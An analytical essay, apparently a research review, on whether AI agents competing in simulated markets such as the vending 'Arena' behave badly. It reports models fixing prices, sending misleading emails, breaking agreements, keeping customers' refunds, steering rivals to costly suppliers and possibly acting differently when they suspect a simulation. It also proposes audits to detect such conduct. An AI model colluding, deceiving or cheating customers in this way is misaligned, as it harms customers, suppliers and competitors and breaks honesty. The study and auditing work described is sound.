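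A seller with more stock than customers can also supply its rival. Vending Times reports that in the July round of the Arena, Opus 5 tried to become a wholesaler while also using discounts and pricing pressure against its competitors. These two plans conflict, because a wholesaler loses income when its retail customers fail.

### Reasons to expect similar conduct

The results might carry over to commercial agents for three reasons. A commercial agent gains when customers leave a competitor, as a Gathering agent gains when it has apples to itself. The commercial agent also has far more ways to draw customers away than the Gathering agent has to keep rivals from the apples, which it does by removing them with a beam. And in simulations that resemble a business, agents behaved badly without being asked to.

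The argument depends most on its third step, and the Arena emails are the best evidence for it. Li and colleagues found that 12.6 per cent of the emails were misaligned, and they compare this rate with results from tests that researchers had designed to tempt models into breaking rules covertly. In those tests, OpenAI's o4-mini did so 8.7 per cent of the time and o3 did so 13.0 per cent of the time. Ordinary competition in the Arena produced a similar rate. Each of the thirteen models sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs. The false claims could reflect poor bookkeeping, but when the researchers left those out, misaligned emails still appeared in 17 of the 20 runs.

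According to Vending Times, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one. The article names the wrong winner of the test, so its counts may also be unreliable. The Harvard Gazette describes a "broad pattern" of misconduct in the runs that Soltes and his colleagues examined.

Masumori and Ikegami generalize furthest. They expect larger models to be more aggressive, though their own data do not support this, and suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents may come to act as entities with their own economic interests. More hopefully, they conclude that cooperative agents would gain access to resources and support, so competition itself could favour good conduct. This could happen in a market where customers and suppliers can identify and avoid dishonest agents. There was little sign of this in the Arena, where Opus 5 paid almost no refunds and finished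 close behind the winner.

There are good replies to this argument. Li and colleagues call the comparison with the covert-action tests only indicative, because the two studies measure different things in different ways. Their agents also dealt only with other language models, and Li and colleagues note that deception and reciprocity may work differently when one side is human. A company could also easily add a rule that the Arena's instructions lacked, such as a ban on discussing prices with competitors. No published Arena result shows how much difference this would make. The rule might work well for a frozen model, because its conduct depends heavily on its instructions. But El and Zou's sellers became slightly more misleading during training, despite an instruction to be truthful.

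The argument is strongest for price-fixing and misleading messages, because an agent needs the same tools for these in a simulation as in a shop. It is weaker for deliberately bankrupting competitors, which the Arena's rules allowed but no published account of a run describes.

### Reasons for doubt

Critics can point out that the designers chose to give agents the beam, and that the survival simulation's instructions even stated what an agent would gain by killing. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar complaint about earlier research on collusion, in which researchers gave agents the means to collude or steered them towards it. Its own experiment tests whether agents will take an optional collusion tool after being told plainly that it is secret and unfair, and whether a refusal holds when the offer is described differently.

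This objection is fair to the survival simulation but weaker in commerce, where every seller can already cut its prices and write to a competitor. Opus 4.6 used ordinary email to send rivals to expensive suppliers, without a tool designed for that purpose. Perolat and colleagues defend the beam on related grounds. In earlier experiments, people could pay a fee to fine each other, which changed only the scores. The beam removes a player from the field and takes up its user's time, which they consider more realistic because the effects occur inside the game. The effects of a price war similarly occur inside the market.

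A second doubt is that a seller with frozen weights lacks the learning mechanism that led the Gathering agents to attack, so we cannot predict its conduct from the 2017 evidence. But the seller can still change its conduct during a run, as the language models in the orchard did when they read in their own notes that restraint was pointless. Its owner can also select for profit without training. A company that tries five models, or five versions of an instruction, and keeps the one that earns the most is slowly doing what a reward update does. If the best earner got its results by misleading suppliers, the company would be selecting for that too, perhaps without knowing it.

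The customers and suppliers in the Arena were simulated, and some models suspected this. In Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*, Andon Labs' co-founder replies that this differs from a person playing a video game because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that a model would behave as badly in a real shop. It does suggest that a model might mistake real customers for simulated ones and treat them carelessly. Evidence on how such beliefs affect behavior is mixed, since GPT-4o and Fable 5 seemed to react in opposite ways.

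The agents most like commercial sellers seldom attacked anyone. Instead, they fixed prices, misled each other and kept customers' refunds. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the apple games are the right model for business. Leibo and colleagues argue that one must ask whether a real situation resembles Gathering, where attacking is the harder skill, or Wolfpack, where cooperating is. A seller can propose a common price in one email or undercut a competitor by changing one number, but ruining a competitor takes weeks of deliberate losses, a good guess at how much cash the competitor has, and enough stock to serve its customers afterwards.

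If that is right, today's agents may collude more than they attack because attacking is difficult and gains them little at the Arena's stakes. More capable agents might then attack more often in markets where removing a rival is worth more. No experiment has tested whether stronger models are better at ruining competitors.

Collusion may carry over to commercial agents less well than the Arena results suggest. Li and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that collusion between language-model pricing agents weakens when the agents differ, as those of real firms usually do. This weakening would not occur if competing firms bought the same agent from one supplier. High prices in a simulation may also have a cause other than collusion, such as agents adding a fixed markup regardless of what the rival does. Tran and Yu therefore consider evidence from outcomes alone insufficient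 to establish collusion or rule it out, and warn that their results "should not be read as evidence that deployed trading systems are safe".

They propose testing a deployed agent by repeating their forced price cut in a replica of its market. If a replica is impossible, an auditor could force cuts in some real markets and compare them with similar markets left alone, though the results would be less precise. To test for exclusion, an auditor could add a rival that is short of cash to the replica and see whether the agent lowers its prices, withholds supplies or carries on as before.
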